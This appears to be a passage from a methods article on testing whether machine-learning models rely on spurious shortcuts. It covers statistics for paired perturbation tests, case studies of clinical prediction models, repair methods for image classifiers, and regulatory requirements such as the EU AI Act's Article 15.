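Item-level results also show how missing answers affect the score. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) compares a model trained on altered claims with the original model, which gave no usable answer for 281 of the 750 claims in one dataset. The trained model seemed to do 2.11 points worse on that dataset, but on the 469 claims that both models answered, the gap was 1.07 points and was not significant (p = 0.511). With missing answers counted as errors, the trained model was 33.6 points better.

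### Many variants of the same question

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but Kutakh's 1,000 pairs came from a dataset built on only 100 original problems. When Haiku solved the problems by writing code one step at a time, 25 pairs got worse and 11 got better, so z is 2.3. Up to nine of the 25 were versions of a single problem, about corn and cannoli. Without those nine, the counts are 16 and 11 and z is less than 1, so nearly all the evidence for a general drop came from that problem.

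A mixed model allows for this by giving each original problem its own difficulty. Długosz and colleagues used one to re-evaluate GSM-Symbolic:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁v + uₜ,

where v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and uₜ describes how easy problem t is for the model. The estimate of interest is β₁, the effect of being a variant. For Microsoft's phi-2, the odds of success on a variant were 0.23 times the odds on the original. If phi-2 had a 60% chance of solving some problem, its chance on a variant would be about 26%. Its average score fell less than that, from 60.0% to 39.7%, because many problems were so easy or so hard for it that changing the odds made little difference.

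To control for difficulty, the tester adds another term, as Długosz and colleagues did for the size of the numbers.

This mixed model assumes that the edit changes the log-odds equally for every problem, but the corn and cannoli problem makes that doubtful. Długosz and colleagues partly guarded against this by recomputing the estimates 2,000 times, each time with a new random selection of problems and all their variants. If one problem is responsible for the effect, the estimate changes a lot when that problem is not selected.

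*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which serve the same purpose without a full mixed model. Ignoring the clusters can make results look much more precise than they are. As noted in an earlier section, differences between problems accounted for about 46% of the variance in Gemma2-9b's results. With 50 variants per problem, its 5,000 answers are therefore roughly as informative about school mathematics in general as 210 answers to unrelated problems.

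### Many edits and random answers

A tester who tests 20 harmless edits at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

In the GSM-Symbolic results, eight of the 20 models had p-values below 0.05, but after this correction only phi-2's drop remains significant. Its p-value was below 0.001, which passed the threshold of 0.0025. The next smallest was 0.013, well above its threshold of 0.0026. Długosz and colleagues still discuss all eight models because they wanted to understand individual models more than to test a general claim.

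The tester should correct for every comparison made, including those left out of the paper. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of altered French questions, applies Holm's correction jointly to 48 comparisons, covering six models, two strengths of edit and four measures. UNMASK uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict because it limits the share of false discoveries rather than the chance of making any. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies the same procedure to 408 McNemar tests at once. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for edits to investigate further, whereas Holm's correction is better for a claim that a particular model has a fault.

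Language models add another source of chance, because many give different answers when asked the same question twice. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, two attempts will produce one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time. The tester should therefore run the unedited questions twice and measure how many answers change, because a flip rate means little without this baseline.

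Asking every question several times in each version reduces the noise. For each question i, the tester subtracts the share of right answers after the edit from the share before it to get dᵢ. The average of these differences estimates the drop, with a standard error of s/√n, where s is their standard deviation and n is the number of questions. In the example of a model that knows 22% of the 175 answers and guesses the rest, guessing alone typically shifts the difference in total score by about seven answers. With ten attempts per version, it shifts the difference between the average total scores by about two answers.

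To reduce noise in the scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends collecting several answers to each question, or using next-token probabilities where they are available. It advises against changing the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, for this purpose, because the result could then describe a model that behaves differently from the one people use. Repeating the questions cannot make up for having too few of them, since a drop on 175 questions may still be peculiar to those 175.

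### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs depends on the size of the drop and on how many answers change in either direction. Let δ be the drop and q the share of pairs whose correctness changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level, a tester needs about

n ≈ 7.85 q/δ²

independent pairs. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level with the 80% chance of detection.

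| Share of pairs that change | Pairs needed for a 2-point drop | Pairs needed for a 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 630 |
| 40% | 7,850 | 1,250 |

Pairing reduces the number of questions required most when the model's answers are stable. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78% by comparing two unrelated sets takes about 6,500 questions in each.

If a quarter of the answers switch between right and wrong, a test with 175 questions can reliably detect only a drop of about 11 points. The test was therefore too small to settle whether a 6-point drop was real, unless GPT-5's answers were far more stable than guesses. A short pilot can estimate q, the share of answers that switch, before the tester runs the full experiment.

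### Passes that mean little

A test with too few pairs will often miss a real effect, so "no significant drop" is weak evidence that a model is robust. The confidence interval is more informative. In the comparison of claim-checking models, the interval ran from a loss of 3.60 points to a gain of 1.46, so the trained model could still have been noticeably worse. Stable accuracy can also hide losses on some examples and gains on others. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) makes this point about language models given irrelevant context.

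Passing the test is evidence only about the cue that the edit changed. A speech detector unaffected by added silence may still rely on a shortcut in the low frequencies. The edit may also have failed to remove the cue, in which case a model that depends on it would be expected to give the same answer. Wang and Lu exclude image pairs in which the removal failed.

The model may have seen the variants in training. The GSM-Symbolic dataset has been public since 2024, so a newer model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 could have learned from it, despite Kutakh's argument that its variants were never on the internet. Testers can generate new, private variants for each model, but a model trained on other variants from the same templates may still have an advantage, as BERT did after training on HANS.

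Passing an invariance test can be misleading when a model responds to too little of its input. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes training that makes language models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to follow. A model trained this way would do well on invariance tests but could do worse when a cue is useful.

Gurram found a similar effect in medical models. None of 12 variations in training or system design, and none of 270 rules for turning outputs into decisions, improved a model's ability to distinguish an erased lesion from an intact one. The apparent gains came from answering "absent" or "refer" more readily. Gurram's own model found none of the 48 collapsed lungs in a new group of patients, and a model that never reports a collapsed lung would pass every test in which software erases one.

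Passing an invariance test therefore counts for little unless the model also passes an answer-changing test, such as removing the shadow from a scan.

### Which features deserve the name "spurious"

These checks can establish that a model depends on a feature. Researchers decide separately whether the dependence is a fault, and they use different definitions of "spurious" to do so.

A predictive feature is not necessarily spurious just because it does not cause the label. Most medical diagnosis relies on features that the disease causes, such as a shadow on a scan. In Rubio and colleagues' causal diagram, the software that produces synthetic speech causes both the traces of synthesis and the telltale silences. They treat only the silences as spurious, because those depend on incidental choices by whoever built the software, while the traces come with synthesis itself and so accompany synthetic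 speech more reliably.

Kaushik and colleagues define a feature as spurious if changing it leaves the correct label unchanged. This works well for film reviews, where the text determines the label. It works less well for scans, because editing the image does not change whether the patient has the disease, so even a shadow caused by the disease would count as spurious. In such cases, the correct label should be what a competent reader could conclude from the edited image.

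Both definitions leave some cases hard to decide. D'Amour and colleagues note that surgical ink can carry real information about a doctor's suspicions. Gu and colleagues treat reliance on common diagnoses as a shortcut, but concede that it is "not unreasonable" when the question is little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes another approach, in which the people responsible for an algorithm name an "impermissible proxy", something it should not be predicting. If the algorithm predicts the proxy as well as it predicts the intended outcome, that is a reason to reject the claim that it measures what its makers say it does. For example, if a hospital named patients' bills as an impermissible proxy, a score meant to identify the sickest patients would fail if it predicted bills as well as it predicted sickness. This makes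 the value judgement explicit, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right proxy.

A purely practical definition would count a feature as spurious only if using it lowers accuracy where the predictor will be used. By that standard, the tag is acceptable at the first hospital but not at one where it appears at random. But average accuracy can hide harm to particular patients, as Salaudeen and colleagues found with chest X-rays. Even at the first hospital, a predictor that relies on the tag misses every sick patient scanned on another machine, and the hospital has to decide whether the higher average accuracy justifies missing them.

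## Where the tests fit in model development

People who have already seen a high validation score have a reason to excuse the shortcut behind it. A hospital should therefore decide which cues it can accept before anyone trains a model. Stress tests then add a layer to ordinary development:

1. Write down the required behaviours. For each one, name an edit or subgroup that would test it and the highest failure rate that users could accept.
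2. Train several candidate predictors and validate them on held-out data.
3. Freeze the candidates, including the preprocessing and any cut-off that turns scores into decisions.
4. Run a first suite of stress tests and use it to choose among candidates with practically equal validation scores.
5. Run a second suite, kept back until now, on the chosen predictor.
6. If the predictor fails, repair it or restrict its use.
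7. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, its data or the software around it.

The fourth step often doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose three skin-lesion networks score 90.2%, 90.1% and 89.9% on 1,000 held-out pictures, and drawing ink beside the lesion changes 31%, 12% and 3% of their answers, respectively. The differences in accuracy are well within the margin of error, so the developer can choose the third network. But if the cue, in this case ink, is more reliable than the true sign, the developer has to decide how much held-out accuracy to give up. The first test suite should cover every required behaviour, because a model's rank on one stress test is a poor guide to its rank on another.

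### Why some tests must be kept back

Once a developer has used a stress test to choose or train a model, its results on that test are no longer independent evidence about the model. Suppose 20 candidates each handle a certain edit correctly 70% of the time, and the developer tries each on 200 edited inputs. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average, by luck. A developer who picks that model and reports its score will overstate its accuracy by about six points on average.

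Training on the test makes its results even less reliable. BERT, for example, scored 100% on HANS after training on examples built from the same templates. The second suite therefore needs different edits as well as new examples. If the first suite used violet ink, the second could use another colour or a sticker. If developers repair the model after it fails the second suite, that suite has also guided development, so the repaired model needs a third.

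### A heart-failure model tested after freezing

Li, Zhou and Li (2026) followed part of this sequence in *Feature-token clinical transformer for 24-h landmark mortality risk stratification*. Their model estimates whether an intensive-care patient with heart failure will die before leaving hospital, using data from the first 24 hours in intensive care. They developed it on 11,156 stays at one Boston hospital, froze the model and its preprocessing, and tested it on 9,837 patients from 208 other American hospitals. Its AUC was 0.849 on held-out Boston patients and 0.804 at the other hospitals.

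They then tested the frozen model on the external patients under six conditions chosen in advance.

| Condition | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | |
| Only variables found in both databases | 0.794 | −0.010 |
| 15% of observations hidden | 0.790 | −0.014 |
| Every hospital given equal weight | 0.788 | −0.016 |
| Stricter limit on missing values per variable | 0.787 | −0.017 |
| First 12 hours only | 0.775 | −0.029 |
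| First 6 hours only | 0.762 | −0.042 |

Three of these conditions test robustness to missing data: hiding observations, restricting the variables to those in both databases, and the stricter limit on missing values. The losses were small. With six hours of data, the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 76 times in 100, compared with 80 times with the full day. A predictor without any shortcut would also do worse with less information. The six-hour figure doesn't apply to every patient six hours after admission, because the study excluded anyone who died or left intensive care within 24 hours.

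Weighting hospitals equally is a partial test for shortcuts. If the model relied on a practice that Boston shares with the largest hospitals in the external data, giving those hospitals less weight should lower its score. The score fell only slightly, which is mildly reassuring, but an average over 208 hospitals cannot show which features the model used. The model's lower score outside Boston could also reflect a shortcut, or just differences in patients and records.

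The model's inputs include a plausible shortcut, a flag for each variable that shows whether the hospital recorded a value. Li and colleagues note that taking a measurement can itself reflect a clinician's concern, so the flags could make the model depend on one hospital's routines. The kidney-injury models that D'Amour and colleagues retrained had the same problem.

None of the six conditions isolates this cue. When Li and colleagues hid observations, software filled in the values and the flags changed to "missing", so the loss of 0.014 combines lost information with misleading flags. In a separate experiment, they removed the component that represents missingness, and the resulting model scored 0.795. A model can therefore do almost as well without the component, but this result doesn't measure how much the original model relies on it.

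A contrastive test could answer the question. The tester would pick patients whose measured value is close to what the software would have filled in, change only the flag that marks the value as missing, and record how the predicted risk changes. The edited records would be realistic, because that flag normally accompanies a filled-in value. If the predicted risk changed a lot, clinicians would have to judge whether a doctor's decision to order a test is acceptable evidence.

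The published figures also leave some doubt about the size of the losses. The 95% intervals for the unaltered data (0.788 to 0.820) and for 15% hidden observations (0.770 to 0.810) overlap, and Li and colleagues report an interval for the paired difference only for the comparison with a rival model. The interval for the Boston test is based on 223 deaths and the external one on 1,319, so the Boston interval should be wider, but it is narrower.

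### Measurement noise in a blood test for cancer

A perturbation test can have an even narrower purpose, such as checking whether a model is robust to variation in its measurements. Hinestrosa, Sears and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier*, built a test for early pancreatic cancer from seven proteins carried by tiny particles in the blood. The training set contained 105 people with cancer and 545 without. They measured how much repeated readings of each protein varied within a patient, then randomly altered the training data by similar amounts. The average AUC across 100 altered datasets was 0.967, compared with 0.971 for the original data.

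This is good evidence that ordinary laboratory variation would not disrupt the classifier. It does not show whether the classifier relies on shortcuts, because random noise affects cancer and control samples alike and leaves any systematic difference between them in place. The blood came from several sample collections, and if cancer and control samples tended to come from different ones, the classifier could have learned differences in storage or handling, just as X-ray models learned to recognise hospitals. Comparing control samples from different collections would be a better check for this.

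Hinestrosa and colleagues also used the perturbation results to help choose the final algorithm, so those results belong to the fourth step of the sequence and are not held-out evidence. They then locked the classifier and tested it on 113 new people. It detected 27 of 30 cancers and classified 77 of 83 controls as negative.

A classifier trained mostly on cancer patients and healthy people might learn a shortcut, recognising illness in general. In that validation set, 15 of the 83 controls had diabetes or pancreatitis, and the classifier wrongly flagged one of them. That is encouraging, but with only 15 people, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

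### Building clinical expectations into a model

Vallon and colleagues, who trained prostate-cancer models to respect clinicians' expectations, put more work into the first step of the sequence. They surveyed five clinicians and, when most agreed on the direction of a feature's effect, discussed that feature further with a clinical collaborator. They settled on nine of the 23 features, including age, cancer stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood.

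They checked these expectations with what amounts to a directional test. For each level of each feature, they set every test patient's value to that level and averaged the predicted survival. A model trained on 68,345 men had an AUC of 0.77 but broke the expected pattern for several features, even at levels with plenty of training data. A model trained with the nine expectations as constraints also had an AUC of 0.77 and followed the pattern.

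Even when a problem is underspecified, some constraints reduce performance. When Vallon and colleagues imposed constraints that contradicted the clinicians' expectations, performance fell, which makes it more likely that those expectations describe real patterns in the data.

Such a constraint guarantees the required direction, so passing the same test afterwards provides no evidence about anything else. For example, the constraints did not cover insurance status or type of hospital, and a model could still use either as a shortcut. The heart-failure and blood-test studies tested how well performance held up, not whether individual features had the effects clinicians expect.

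### What to do after a failed test

The tester should first confirm that the edit was sound, using checks such as relabelling and placebo edits, and then find out where the fault arose. *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four places where an analysis can go wrong: the choice of data, the translation of the goal into a mathematical problem, the algorithm and the code. Suppose a network gives different answers for two hospitals. It may have learned a spurious correlation from the data, or a bug may be cropping one hospital's pictures, in which case retraining would be a waste of time.

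If the cue is separate from the genuine evidence, the simplest repair is to remove it from every input, for example by cropping out the ink. Otherwise, the developer can collect examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, add a constraint, or correct the trained model. If none of these works, a hospital can restrict the model's use, perhaps to photographs of unmarked skin. This helps only if the staff or the software can recognise the excluded cases.

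Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct a trained image classifier. Two are established methods:

- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, continues training with extra weight on the groups where the loss is highest.

The other three use techniques for explaining a model's decisions:

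- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue, removes that component and retrains the later layers.
- RR-ClArC adds a penalty to the training loss when the output is sensitive to movement in that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, generates versions of each picture that change the classifier's answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the correct answer changed too. If it did not, the edited picture joins the training data under its original label.

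Delzer and Bender deliberately made the problem hard. Eight of their nine datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and each group that broke the spurious correlation made up 1% of those images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue for five of the nine datasets. The two tumour datasets differ in how the colour cue is distributed between the classes.

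| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tumour, hospital colour, cue linked to both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour, hospital colour, cue linked to one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
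| Ovarian follicle stage, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent, with the highest average in six of the nine datasets. But on one tumour dataset it did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. A repair can therefore harm the patients it should help, so the repaired model has to be validated and stress tested again.

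The comparison also favours CFKD in some ways. Its teacher here was a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD indirect access to information that the other methods lacked. A human expert might supply the same information, but the study did not test one. Reweighting had to reuse training pictures that the network had usually already learned to classify perfectly, although its inventors recommend new ones. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

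All the methods except CFKD need labels that show which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels with SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method, but failed to get usable ones for four of the nine datasets. On the follicle pictures, RR-ClArC scored 79.8% with the true labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, worse than with no correction.

Choosing the settings for each method was just as difficult. Most validation sets contained only two pictures from each minority group, so a single picture could change the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that is right 40% of the time in one of these groups has a 16% chance of getting both pictures right, while one that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of missing at least one. Validation scores were also consistently higher than test scores. In one experiment with the follicle pictures, the P-ClArC model with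 the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test pictures, while another setting would have reached 81.1%. A developer who has only a few examples that break the correlation may therefore gain more from collecting more of them than from trying another repair method.

### What rules and reporting standards require

The main European requirement is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, says these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not prescribe measurement methods but requires the Commission to encourage their development.

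These duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

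Article 15 requires robustness in general but does not mention shortcuts. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define any of the three terms. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a list of actions to demonstrate compliance, calls for reports of tests "under difficult or imperfect conditions" in its entry on robustness. Adding measurement noise, as in the blood-test study, seems to fit that description.

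A general robustness test can even favour a model that relies on a shortcut. In the example of scans with printed tags, blurring the picture might hide a faint shadow but leave a bold tag readable, so a model that relies on the tag would look more robust than one that relies on the shadow. To find out which kind of model it has, a provider must change the tag alone, which Article 15 does not expressly require.

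TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is guidance on how to report studies of clinical prediction models, and PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the quality, risk of bias and applicability of such models. Li and colleagues used both for the heart-failure study, but none of their tests isolated a shortcut, so following these standards evidently does not ensure that anyone has run a test that does.

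In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance for relevant subgroups and consider how they will monitor devices after release. Subgroup results can expose a shortcut only if the subgroups separate patients with the cue it relies on from patients without it. Under separate guidance from December 2024, a maker can seek advance approval for planned changes to a model, together with the tests each change must pass. Those tests could include shortcut tests.

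In influential 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advised banks to check how small changes in inputs affect a model's output, to try extreme values, and to have people independent of the developers challenge the model. The first check resembles a perturbation test. Whether it reveals that the model relies on a shortcut depends on which inputs the bank changes and whether the bank has decided beforehand how the output should respond.

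### The cost of testing and the case for monitoring

Many perturbation tests take little computing time. The heart-failure model processes 1,000 prepared records in 9.4 milliseconds on one graphics processor, so running all 9,837 external patients takes about a tenth of a second, not counting data preparation. Tests on large language models take more computing time, particularly when the model attempts each question repeatedly.

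Expert time is usually harder to find. Vallon and colleagues say that collecting reliable clinical knowledge takes a lot of time, and only six clinicians took part in a later experiment that compared their models. CFKD produced four edited pictures for every original, or about 4,000 for a set of 1,000. An expert who spent ten seconds on each would need about 11 hours.

A developer might prefer to spend time monitoring the model after release rather than running these tests. Testers have to guess which cues matter and how conditions might change, whereas monitoring covers the changes that actually happen, including those nobody predicted. It also uses real cases, so there are no artificial edits to validate.

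Broderick and colleagues report that the team behind *The Economist*'s 2020 election forecast had made flawed assumptions about how opinion in different states moves together. The team noticed some of the errors only after the forecast was public, when certain prediction intervals looked implausible, and had to change the model and explain why. Monitoring caught the problem, but the team did not need the election result to see it, so checking the same intervals before publication might have caught it earlier.

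Monitoring accuracy also requires outcomes, which can arrive late. A hospital learns whether a heart-failure patient survived when the patient dies or goes home, but it would have to wait ten years for the outcomes the prostate-cancer models predict. Small changes in accuracy also take many patients to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in AUROC from 0.804 to 0.762, a hospital would need roughly 370 deaths, or about 2,800 patients at the mortality rate in the external data. The 208 hospitals in that dataset contributed an average of 47 patients each.

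The model's influence on decisions can also distort the results. If a high risk score leads doctors to treat a patient who then survives, the score looks like a false alarm in the record.

A shortcut may not affect the monitored average while the correlation holds. If the first hospital in the tag example changed how it assigns patients to machines, accuracy would fall, but the hospital would find out only after the predictor had misclassified more patients. Editing the tag on a few scans before release would have exposed the predictor's dependence on it.

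Testing before release is a better use of effort than monitoring for cues that somebody can name and edit. Monitoring is more useful for changes nobody thought to test, and stress-test results can help it catch problems sooner. If a test shows that the heart-failure model relies on whether doctors ordered a certain blood test, the hospital can track how often they order it. A change in that rate could show up within days, long before there were enough deaths to measure a loss of accuracy.
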